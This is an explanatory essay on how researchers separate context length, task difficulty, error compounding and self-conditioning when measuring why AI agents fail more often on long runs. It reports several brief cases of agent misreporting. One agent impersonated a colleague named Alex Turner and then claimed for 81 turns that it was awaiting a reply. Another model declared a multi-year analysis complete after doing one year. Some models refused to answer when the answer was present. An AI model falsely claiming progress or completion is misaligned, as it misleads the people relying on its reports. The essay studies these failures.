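# Separating context length from task difficulty when measuring AI agent degradation

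## Why longer agent runs fail more often, and why the cause is hard to identify

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the working definition "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A program called the harness sends the model its instructions and the task. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run tests. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, and the model outputs its next action. One action and its result make up a step, and the full record of a run's steps is its trajectory.

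A model's context is the text it receives before each output: instructions, earlier messages, tool results and its own past outputs. Researchers measure context length in tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, distinguishes the interaction history, which is the record of everything that has happened, from the model context, which is whatever the harness puts into one call to the model. In the simplest harness the two are the same, so the context grows with every step.

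How fast the context grows depends on the work. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) collected successful agent runs of three kinds. Software-repair runs averaged 19 rounds and 8,800 tokens, web searches 30 rounds and 35,300 tokens, and office-style work with files and tools nearly 60 rounds and 122,800 tokens. Software repair therefore used about 450 tokens a round and office work about 2,100, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to context length.

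Every model also has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in and produce in one call. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for its others. A request that exceeds the window returns an error, so harnesses shorten the context of a long run before it reaches that limit. The usual method is compaction, in which a model summarizes the full history and the run continues from the summary alone. A fresh-context restart removes the history entirely and starts a new conversation, but leaves files and other results outside the conversation unchanged.

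Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), nine models used tool calls to follow a hidden chain of nodes, with each call revealing only the next link. DeepSeek-V3 completed every chain of two or four links, 67% of chains of eight and 27% of chains of sixteen. These are old models, and newer ones would probably complete much longer chains, but many benchmarks show the same kind of decline. Researchers disagree about its cause.

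### The candidate explanations

The simplest explanation for why longer runs fail more often is that longer tasks are harder. Task difficulty here means how likely an agent is to fail for reasons other than the length of its context at the time. Moving a codebase to a new database takes more steps than a one-line fix, but it also requires decisions that an agent might get wrong even with nothing else in its context.

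Error compounding makes a long task less likely to succeed even when none of its steps is hard, because more things have to go right.

Context rot is a fall in a model's performance as its context grows, with the task itself unchanged. For its report *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a vendor of retrieval software, tested 18 models on simple questions while varying the amount of irrelevant text around the answer. Accuracy fell as the text got longer. Anthropic offers two possible reasons in a guide. The first is that every token in a transformer, the architecture behind these models, can attend to every other, so *n* tokens have *n*² relationships. The second is that training data contains more short sequences than long ones. Both are plausible, but the guide presents no experiment for either.

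The remaining explanation is that the context contains the model's own earlier errors, which make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found this effect and named it self-conditioning.

Errors can also persist outside the text. An agent that breaks a file at step 10 still has a broken file at step 50, even if its context is short by then. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term trajectory-induced degradation for every case in which earlier execution makes later work harder, including context rot. It cites ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked software bugs, where agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct repository and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes.

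### What compounding alone predicts

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p* and the task needs *n* steps. Then

success = *p*ⁿ

and the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s* is

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

To derive the second formula, Sinha and colleagues assume that *p* stays the same throughout the task, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself, so any single error makes the task fail. They call these assumptions simplifying.

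Success falls below one half at 69 steps when *p* = 0.99, and at 693 steps when *p* = 0.999. When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*), so this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore take on a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a 69-step task, the 99% agent succeeds about half the time and the 99.9% agent about 93% of the time.

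A drop in an agent's success rate on longer tasks is not evidence of context rot. Even if the agent began every step with an empty context and every step were equally easy, its success rate would still fall to one half as tasks got longer. One half is also the success rate usually used to define an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability.

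Peng and colleagues use *p*ⁿ as a null model, a baseline that any further explanation has to improve on. Their example is an agent that makes four independent repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time. Compounding predicts that it completes all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of attempts. If it actually completes all four in only 10%, something other than compounding has to account for the gap. The agent may have damaged the repository, lost track of the goal or performed worse because the transcript was long, and the gap alone does not show which.

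The assumptions behind *p*ⁿ don't hold on real tasks. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes succeed at a higher rate than *p*ⁿ, and agents whose mistakes spoil later steps succeed at a lower rate. When steps differ in difficulty, the overall chance of success is the product of their separate probabilities, so one step with a 90% chance and another with an 80% chance give 72%.

Average reliability can also mislead, because the compounding formula describes one agent on one kind of step. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The projection probably averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, in which case the near-perfect ones supply most of the successes.

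### Why length is partly a result of failure

Difficulty lowers the success rate directly, because hard steps fail more often, and hard tasks also tend to need more steps. Each step adds text, so more steps mean a longer context. If context rot occurs, the longer context then lowers accuracy on later steps. Errors also lengthen the context, because an agent that breaks a test takes extra steps to find out why. A failed run can therefore end with a long context even if the length didn't cause the failure.

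Measuring degradation requires separating required steps, which a competent solution needs, from realised steps, which a given run took. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define the number of required steps as the minimum number of effective actions under an optimal policy. They count eight such actions for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, regardless of how many an agent uses. In their view, an agent that spends 50 actions failing at one part of a simple task has failed at a short task.

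*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In a plot of success against the number of steps taken, this counts as a long run that failed, even though the decisive mistake came near the start. Across 95 failed runs, the median fault occurred about 18% of the way through, a figure that is approximate because a language model did the annotation.

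Length and difficulty are also hard to separate in run logs. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed coding runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. This gap could come from task difficulty rather than length. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents and found that all of them had longer runs on harder tasks, but that among agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps. Whether failed runs are longer or shorter can also depend on how agents give up. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer on three of the four datasets but shorter on the fourth, a function-calling test, because models there tended to stop early on difficult tasks.

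A short context can also lengthen a run. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for terminal work, reports a campaign in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed, leaving agents with only a fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

Lengthening the required work does not identify the cause either, at least with natural tasks. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), another paper on agent training, notes that tasks with a higher minimum number of actions also have more missing information and more actions to get right. Context length also tends to rise with the required work. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), where agents restore missing parts of web applications, tasks with more dependent repairs brought longer contexts, but among runs with contexts of similar length, success still fell as the number of repairs rose. This is evidence against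 context length being the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

### The question, and what each explanation predicts

Separating these causes requires knowing how the same agent would perform at the same point in the same task with a shorter or longer context. The model, harness, files and remaining action budget all have to stay fixed while the context changes.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When to Forget*, ran this comparison on a course-selection task. They stopped an agent, restored the same state several times, and kept, summarised or deleted a record of six failed checks. At step 15, the agent succeeded in all five repetitions with the full record and failed in all five with either the summary or no record. At step 27, it recovered in two steps with either the full record or the summary, but took twelve steps when the record was deleted. This is a single trajectory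 that the researchers chose as an illustration, but it shows a difficulty with the question, because shortening the context also removes information, and how much that matters changes as the task proceeds.

The explanations make different predictions about three measurements: per-step accuracy, the effect of padding (adding text the task does not need), and the effect of a fresh-context restart. Per-step accuracy is the share of steps that the agent gets right. Sinha and colleagues count a step as right if it correctly updates the previous state, even if that state was already wrong. Otherwise, one early slip in a running sum would make every later addition count as an error. A related measure, the per-step hazard, is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed before.

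| Explanation | Per-step accuracy | Padding | Fresh-context restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Lower on hard steps, whatever the context length | No effect | No gain |
| Error compounding | Level throughout the run | No effect | No gain |
| Context rot | Falls as the context grows, even in runs without errors | Lowers accuracy | Raises accuracy |
| Self-conditioning | Falls after errors, level in runs without them | No effect | Raises accuracy if the old context held errors |
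| Damaged files | Falls after errors | No effect | No gain until someone repairs the files |

These predictions assume each cause acts alone, but in practice several may act together. A successful restart doesn't show whether context rot or self-conditioning was the cause, because it removes both the length and the errors. Padding can help distinguish them because it adds length without adding errors. A fall in accuracy over the course of a run is weak evidence for any of these causes, because the last steps of a task may be its hardest.

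A restart that fails to help is also hard to interpret. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) separates information that an agent can look up again, such as which tasks depend on which, from information that exists only in its history, such as how often an approach has failed. A restart deletes both, and losing the second kind could cancel a real gain from the shorter context.

In Mittal's tests on three synthetic task families, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 with each doubling of the number of operations when the harness kept the context short, and by 0.44 when it kept the full history. Mittal concludes that step count drives the decline and context length does not, but acknowledges that shortening the context also removed part of the model's earlier reasoning. The result is therefore good evidence that crude truncation does harm, but much weaker evidence that a long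 context is harmless.

### Why the cause matters in practice

Clearing the context takes little effort, and people who run agents already do it. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents that worked alone for many hours fell into idling loops despite compaction, and hourly restarts with saved notes helped. Clearing the context is the right kind of remedy if context rot or self-conditioning causes the failures. If the cause is compounding errors, the remedy is to make fewer errors per step or add checks that catch errors before they spread. If the cause is hard steps, the remedy is a more capable model or better information.

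In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found more than one problem in the same family of tasks. On three hard programs, fresh sessions made faster early progress than a continued session, but with the newer of two models they finished clearly higher on only one. On a different program, a single agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing because it ran too few checks of its own. Adding one sentence that told the agent to examine the original program's behaviour first raised the pass rate to 75%.

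Clearing the context can also do harm when something else is causing the failures. In *When to Forget*, deleting failure records at every checkpoint lowered the success rate of the small model Qwen3-4B from 96.3% to 73.0%. The harm depends on where the agent's progress is stored. In the *CompAct-Bench* tests, Chen and colleagues interrupted coding runs three quarters of the way through, deleted the conversation and kept the repository. The agent finished 71.9% of the tasks, and 86.1% when it also had a summary. With neither the conversation nor its changes to the repository, it finished 15.6%, partly because it had only a quarter of its actions left. Web searches leave little progress in files, and even with a summary, agents finished only 34.6% of the searches interrupted at the same stage, though they had solved each of those tasks in all three uninterrupted runs.

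## What logs of ordinary agent runs can show

Most of the data on agent failure comes from ordinary benchmark runs, in which nobody controlled context length. Sorting these runs by length usually shows lower success rates for the longer ones. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent built on a DeepSeek model succeeded in 88.7% of the web-research runs that ended within 20 actions, but in 6.9% of those that took 61 to 100. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) compares context lengths directly. On command-line tasks, one Qwen model's failed runs averaged 79,200 tokens and its successful runs averaged 44,400.

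Differences this large can arise even if context length has no effect at all.

### How a mix of tasks produces a decline

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, regardless of context length. Its log contains 100 short runs, 80 of them on easy tasks, and 100 long runs, 20 of them on easy tasks.

| | Successes on easy tasks | Successes on hard tasks | Overall success |
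|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short runs | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| 100 long runs | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50% |

The 30-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks. It disappears under stratification, which means comparing short and long runs separately within each level of difficulty. In both rows, the success rate is 90% on easy tasks and 40% on hard tasks.

Comparing short and long runs on tasks of equal difficulty only works if the researcher knows which tasks are hard. Suppose the difficulty labels are right for three tasks in four, in both short and long runs. Among tasks labelled easy, success is then 86% for short runs and 61% for long ones, because many of the long runs are really on hard tasks. The gap has shrunk only from 30 points to 25, and a reader might mistake the remaining 25 points for an effect of context length.

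Real difficulty labels may be poor measures of how hard a task is for an agent. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, includes experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a developer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between these estimates and the number of tokens agents used. The estimates also fail to identify some of the hardest tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* lists 12 bugs that none of its 19 agents fixed, although experts had estimated less than an hour for each and each fix needed at most ten changed lines in a single file.

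### Grouping tasks by average length

Researchers can use the runs to sort tasks without human labels. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 108 tasks involving software such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. Each model attempted every task three times, with a limit of 100 turns per run. The researchers then split the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns each task took across all the models.

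Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns, but the middle and longest groups hardly differed. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did better on the longest group than on the middle one. If length alone caused the failures, every model should have done worst on the longest group.

Li and colleagues suggest that models sometimes fail because they stop exploring too early. One task asked for an analysis of pop charts for every year of the 1940s. Grok Code Fast 1 analysed 1940, said that the same steps would work for the other years, and declared the task complete at its 66th turn. Early stopping also affects how tasks are grouped by length, because a task that most models abandon quickly has a low average number of turns and counts as short however much work it requires.

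The number of turns is also a poor measure of context length in this benchmark. The models could delete old turns, and if the context still overflowed, the harness removed everything except the user's request and a preview of the last ten turns.

Another comparison in the same study addresses the effect of context length more directly. Depending on the model, roughly 15% to 35% of runs contained an overlong tool output, such as the full source of a web page. The harness cut these outputs to 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, and let the agent page through the rest. Most models succeeded less often in runs with an overlong output than in runs without one, while a few did about equally well in both.

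Li and colleagues note that the tasks behind these outputs were often logically simple, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation. I am still cautious about attributing the drop to context rot, since the two sets of runs cover different tasks. Agents also cause some overlong outputs themselves, for example by listing a whole database when they needed one record. In such a run, the long context may be a sign of a bad decision that would have hurt the agent's performance anyway.

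### Comparing runs with contexts of similar length

*ProgramDistill* tries more directly to separate context from difficulty. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, had to restore features the researchers had removed from working web applications. The number of features to restore, which the paper calls restoration depth, ranged from one to eight, and later features depended on earlier ones. A run counted as a success only if a recorded sequence of user actions then worked from start to finish. Average success fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8.

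Deeper tasks also had longer contexts, so the researchers made three checks. They measured each run's context length as the average number of prompt tokens the model received per step.

The first check was whether prompts grew as success fell. Median prompt size rose from 47,500 tokens at depth 1 to 107,500 at depth 8, but most of that growth came by depth 4, and success kept falling afterwards. The harness deleted older turns once the history passed 150,000 tokens, so prompt size could level off even if the full history kept growing. But the average number of steps rose by only 16% between depths 4 and 8, so the levelling-off is probably mostly real.

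For the second check, the researchers sorted the runs into bands by average prompt size and looked at the success rate within each band. The table gives these rates in percent, with one column per band.

| Restoration depth | 40,000–80,000 tokens | 80,000–120,000 tokens | 120,000–200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 77.1 | 58.9 | 68.8 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 43.4 | 33.9 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
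| 5 | 48.1 | 32.5 | 30.0 |
| 6 | 46.4 | 30.1 | 25.4 |
| 7 | 45.3 | 30.0 | 23.2 |
| 8 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 23.1 |

Longer contexts do not explain the whole decline, because success also falls with depth within the same length band. In the shortest band, it falls by 58.4 points from depth 1 to depth 8, almost as much as the 60.3 points for all runs together. The fall is smaller in the longest band, at 31.5 points, but the depth 1 figure there probably rests on few runs, because prompts that long were unusual at that depth.

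At a fixed depth, success is still lower in longer contexts. At depth 3, it falls from 65.0% in the shortest band to 33.9% in the longest, and at depths 4 to 7 it falls by 18 to 22 points. Context rot could explain these drops, but so could task difficulty, which can vary a great deal between tasks with the same number of missing features.

The third check addresses this. Within each depth, the correlation between prompt size and success was slightly negative, between −0.20 and −0.05. The researchers then centred both quantities within each task by subtracting the task's average from each run's value. For example, if a task's runs average 90,000 tokens and a third of them succeed, a successful run of 100,000 tokens becomes +10,000 tokens and +0.67, counting success as 1. Centring removes differences between tasks, such as the application and the number of features to restore. The correlation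 after centring was +0.11, so runs with longer contexts than usual for their task succeeded slightly more often.

This correlation is weak, explaining about 1% of the variation in outcomes within tasks. It also pools nine models, and centring within a task doesn't remove the differences between them. Astra succeeded on 84.3% of tasks and averaged 229 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 22.3% and averaged 160. If stronger models tend to check their work more and so fill more context, the correlation could be positive even though a longer context harms every model.

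Comparing success rates across context-length bands has a similar problem. Few runs that require restoring eight features (depth 8) have a short context, and some of those may be short because the agent gave up. Their failures would lower the success rate in the shortest band at depth 8 and hide any advantage of a short context.

*ProgramDistill* concludes that longer contexts alone can't explain the decline, and the checks support that. The evidence is weaker for its explanation that dependent repairs are increasingly hard to combine. Error compounding alone would give a success rate of 0.834⁸, or 23.4%, at depth 8, close to the measured 23.1%. The match is partly luck, because an average over nine models doesn't compound as a single model would. Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of tasks at depth 1, which compounds to 72% over eight features, but its measured rate at depth 8 was only 32%. Both of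 its measured rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 tasks at depth 1 and 25 at depth 8.

Agents also put less effort into each feature on deeper tasks. Steps spent observing the working application fell from 34.6 per feature at depth 1 to 8.5 at depth 8. The logs are compatible with two explanations. Agents may wrap up early because their context is filling up, or they may spend a similar amount of effort on any task, whatever its size.

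### Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task

*Beyond Resolution Rates* shows that the relationship between run length and failure reverses when agents are compared on the same task. Across all tasks, each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. In the same-task comparison, which covered the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6.

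The reversal is good evidence that task difficulty produces much of the usual association between length and failure. It doesn't show that longer runs help, because each agent attempted each task only once and every comparison within a task is therefore between different agents. Agents that read the code before editing it and ran more tests had higher success rates, and those habits add steps to a run.

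With other agents, the same kind of comparison can give the opposite result. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested seven harnesses and five models on a single software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. Every run had the same task, so task difficulty can't explain the gap, but differences between the models and harnesses can. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, Kimi-K2 used the most tokens of eight models and had the lowest accuracy. The models also ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved as on the 100 that all of them failed, which suggests that run length depends partly on the model.

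Even the number of steps depends on how an agent groups its commands. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents install and run research software, Grok 4.20 issued an average of 10.4 commands per task, but it chained operations together, so these commands contained 115.3 subcommands.

Comparing repeated runs by the same agent on the same task avoids these differences. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each SWE-bench Verified task and ranked the four runs by token cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. But across tasks, accuracy was lower on the more expensive ones. Most of the apparent drop in accuracy on long runs therefore disappeared when the agent and task were held constant.

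The range of context lengths in this comparison was narrow, though. The longest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. The harness sent the full history with every call, so if each round adds the same amount of text, total input grows with the square of the number of rounds. A run that uses twice as many tokens then ends with a context only about 1.4 times as long. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when a context becomes ten times longer.

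Comparisons of this kind also discard most tasks, because they can't use a task on which every run succeeds or every run fails. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) includes two sets of runs with ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. Only 40.6% of the tasks in one set and 34.8% in the other had both successes and failures. With fewer attempts or a stronger model, even fewer tasks remain. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, Gemini had mixed outcomes in its first three attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, and Astra on only eight. The remaining tasks are of middling difficulty for the agent, and an effect of context on them may not hold for the others.

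Researchers have also used such pairs to study causes other than context. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same Tool Decathlon task, and measures how closely each run's tool calls match those that successful runs usually make. Two runs of equal length can differ greatly on this measure.

### When failure determines the length

Even when the agent and task stay the same, a run may be long because it is failing. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), coding agents handled a series of requests on the same project. At the same round, failing attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones. The paper calls the causal direction ambiguous, since a project in a bad state could cause both the failure and the extra effort. Failed runs in *DeployBench* spent less time inspecting the environment and more time retrying installations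 and builds. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs of a task contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

This makes long contexts look more harmful than they are. Careful checking has the opposite effect, because it lengthens a run and also makes success more likely. A correlation near zero, such as the one in *ProgramDistill*, could mean that context length has no effect or that several influences cancel out.

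Limits on steps, time or cost can also make success appear to fall with length when context length has no effect. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding a bug's fix at each step, however long its context, and submits an answer only once it has found the fix. If the harness stops every run after 100 steps, about 87% of runs succeed. Every run that ends before step 100 is a success, while 98% of those that reach step 100 fail. A plot of success against length would drop sharply at step 100, entirely because of the limit. Statisticians call the stopped runs censored because the log records that they lasted at least 100 steps, but not whether they would have succeeded with more.

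Censoring, where a limit ends a run before the agent finishes, is common in some benchmarks. In *ScienceIDE*, a Qwen model exhausted its budget in 37.3% of attempts and a MiniMax model in 31.6%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* describes an agent that correctly worked out why a code checker was ignoring its exclusion settings, then hit a limit while reading more files, before writing a fix. Losing context can also cause runs to hit a limit. In the *T1* training campaign where agents lost most of their history and repeated finished work, more runs reached their time limits, so some of those long failures came from having too little context. *ProgramDistill* largely avoids censoring, because only one of its feature-restoration runs reached the 1,000-step limit.

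A single average per run also doesn't show when the context grew. If a context grows steadily from almost nothing to 160,000 tokens, its average is 80,000. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated, the median fault came about 18% of the way through, when this context would have held about 29,000 tokens. The analysis would still record the failure against 80,000 tokens, most of which the agent added after its mistake. A regression on individual steps can instead use the context length at the moment of each error. But those lengths still result from the agent's own behaviour, whereas in an experiment the researcher sets the length before the agent acts.

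## Adding irrelevant text to a fixed question

The simplest padding control uses many questions, each with one answer. A researcher asks a model each question on its own, asks it again with several thousand tokens of a novel in the prompt, and compares accuracy between the two conditions.

This design avoids most of the problems with run logs. Each question is compared with itself, with and without the added text, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Failures can't lengthen the context, and there are no earlier steps whose errors could compound or stay in the context. Any difference in accuracy beyond chance comes from the added text.

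If an agent performs worse after irrelevant text is added to a fixed question, the length of that text may not be the cause. Padding can also make the evidence harder to find, move it further from the question, or contain something that looks like an answer.

### Early results with short padding

For *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that each depended on two invented facts. For example, if Ann is younger than Beth and Beth is younger than Carl, is Ann younger than Carl? Each fact had its own paragraph, and the two paragraphs totaled about 250 tokens. The researchers then padded the prompt to 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens. They set three conditions for a fair test: the relevant paragraphs stay identical at every length, the researcher controls where those paragraphs appear, and the padding doesn't contradict them.

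Average accuracy over five models, including GPT-4, fell from 0.92 to 0.68 as the prompts grew to 3,000 tokens. Guessing would give 0.5, so the models ended up closer to guessing than to their original score. Some of the loss came from replies that gave neither "true" nor "false". These counted as errors and became more common as the prompts got longer.

In one version, the padding was only extra copies of the two relevant paragraphs, so there was no irrelevant text to search through or ignore. Accuracy still fell as the input got longer, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant padding.

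These models date from 2023, and 3,000 tokens is a very short context for an agent. The software-repair runs in *CompAct-Bench* added that much in about seven rounds. Later studies used newer models and much longer prompts.

### Padding that resembles the answer

For *Context Rot*, Chroma tested models on inputs up to the limit of their context windows. Most tests hid one sentence (the needle) in a long collection of essays or research papers (the haystack) and asked a question about the needle. The researchers kept the needle and question fixed while increasing the haystack across eight lengths. They also placed the needle at eleven different positions, but its position made no notable difference.

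The similarity between question and needle mattered more. Chroma measured it with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In short inputs, the better models answered well even when the question and needle had little in common. As the haystack grew, accuracy fell faster for these dissimilar pairs than for similar ones. The effects of length and difficulty are therefore not additive, and a test with only easy questions can underestimate the harm from a long context.

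Chroma distinguishes irrelevant text from distractors, which are on the same topic as the needle but don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could not find the answer. Distractors also make the question harder, so these tests don't isolate the effect of length. Agents do face distractors, though, since a codebase can contain many similar functions.

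The same is true of Chroma's most realistic test, which used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations. The researchers selected 306 questions and gave each model two versions of the prompt. The full version contained the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the focused version contained only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the focused prompts. Turning on thinking mode improved results on both versions but didn't close the gap.

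The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. The full prompts were more than 350 times as long as the focused ones, but they also contained distractors and required the model to find the relevant passages, which the researchers had already selected for the focused prompts. The gap therefore probably overstates the effect of length alone.

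Two of the report's three authors cofounded Chroma, which sells retrieval software and stands to benefit from the result. But the company published the code, and Levy and colleagues, who had no such product to sell, had already found an effect in the same direction.

In one of Chroma's tests, models had to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 repeated words with one different word in it, and they did worse on longer lists. This test doesn't add padding to a fixed task, because a longer list requires more copying. The model's own output also fills the context as it works.

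### Finding the evidence and using it

A model might fail on a long prompt because it can't find the evidence or because it can't use what it finds. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put padding between them to make prompts of up to 30,000 tokens. The problems covered school maths, multiple-choice questions, short programs, and sums of three variables from a list of 50.

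In one run, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and question, and counted any deviation as a failure. In another, they asked it to solve the problem. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as it did without them, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. On the sums, its accuracy fell from 96% to below 40% within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8%.

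Failures to find the evidence can't fully explain these losses if the model finds it as reliably when solving as when reciting. The experiment doesn't test that assumption, and an instruction to copy a passage directs the model to the passage, while an instruction to solve a problem doesn't. One example does suggest a failure to use the evidence. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, a model correctly wrote that *x*₂ equals 100, then concluded that it couldn't solve the problem because it didn't have the value of *x*₂.

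Essays can distract a model, so the researchers next used blank space as padding. Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens, and Llama lost 48% on the sums. The researchers then moved the blank space in front of the evidence, so the evidence and question were together at the end of the prompt. Losses still reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

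The strictest test masked the padding, so the model's attention skipped it. The model had the same text to work with as in the short prompt, except that the question came thousands of positions later. The table shows accuracy without padding, in percent, and the change in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no padding | Change | Mistral, no padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
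| Sums of variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Short programs | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Distraction can't explain these losses, because the model could not attend to the padding. Du and colleagues link them to a bias in the positions that models are trained on. This fits Anthropic's suggestion about the shortage of long sequences in training data.

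Masking may itself reduce accuracy, though. Llama lost 50 points on the programs with masked padding but only 19.4 with visible blank space. No test removed both the visible padding and the added distance. The masked test kept the distance, and the test with evidence next to the question kept the visible spaces. Since accuracy fell in both, "length alone" probably covers at least two separate effects.

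Larger models of the time were much less sensitive. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on programs, 1.0 on multiple choice and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths. The Claude results are hard to use, because the paper names two versions of the model and gives identical figures for two tasks.

Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model recited the evidence, then received a new prompt with only the recited text and the question. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without padding. The result supports their view that the long prompt caused the loss, but the remedy only works when the model can find the evidence.

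### Shorter reasoning after padding

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and padding the question shortens that reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put text from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy after padding (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after padding |
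|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points. In a closer look at two of the models on 30 of the problems, most of the drop came from problems of medium and high difficulty, so a benchmark of easy questions could miss it.

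The models mainly did less checking. On a set of easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning shrank by 12.4% before its first candidate answer and by 36.1% after it. To test whether the padding caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue from the same point with different amounts of Shakespeare as padding in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no padding, 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000.

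Context rot can therefore occur even when the evidence is easy to find. The full problem appeared at the end of the prompt, and the researchers found no sign in the reasoning that the model had misunderstood it. Length is also only part of the cause, because simply having unrelated text in the prompt has some effect. A few hundred tokens of padding shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and much longer padding shortened it by about half.

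### More text or more items

A longer input often gives the model more to do as well as more to read. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) varied the two separately in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sets of 2 to 2,000 items and asked for a combined result, such as the number of positive reviews.

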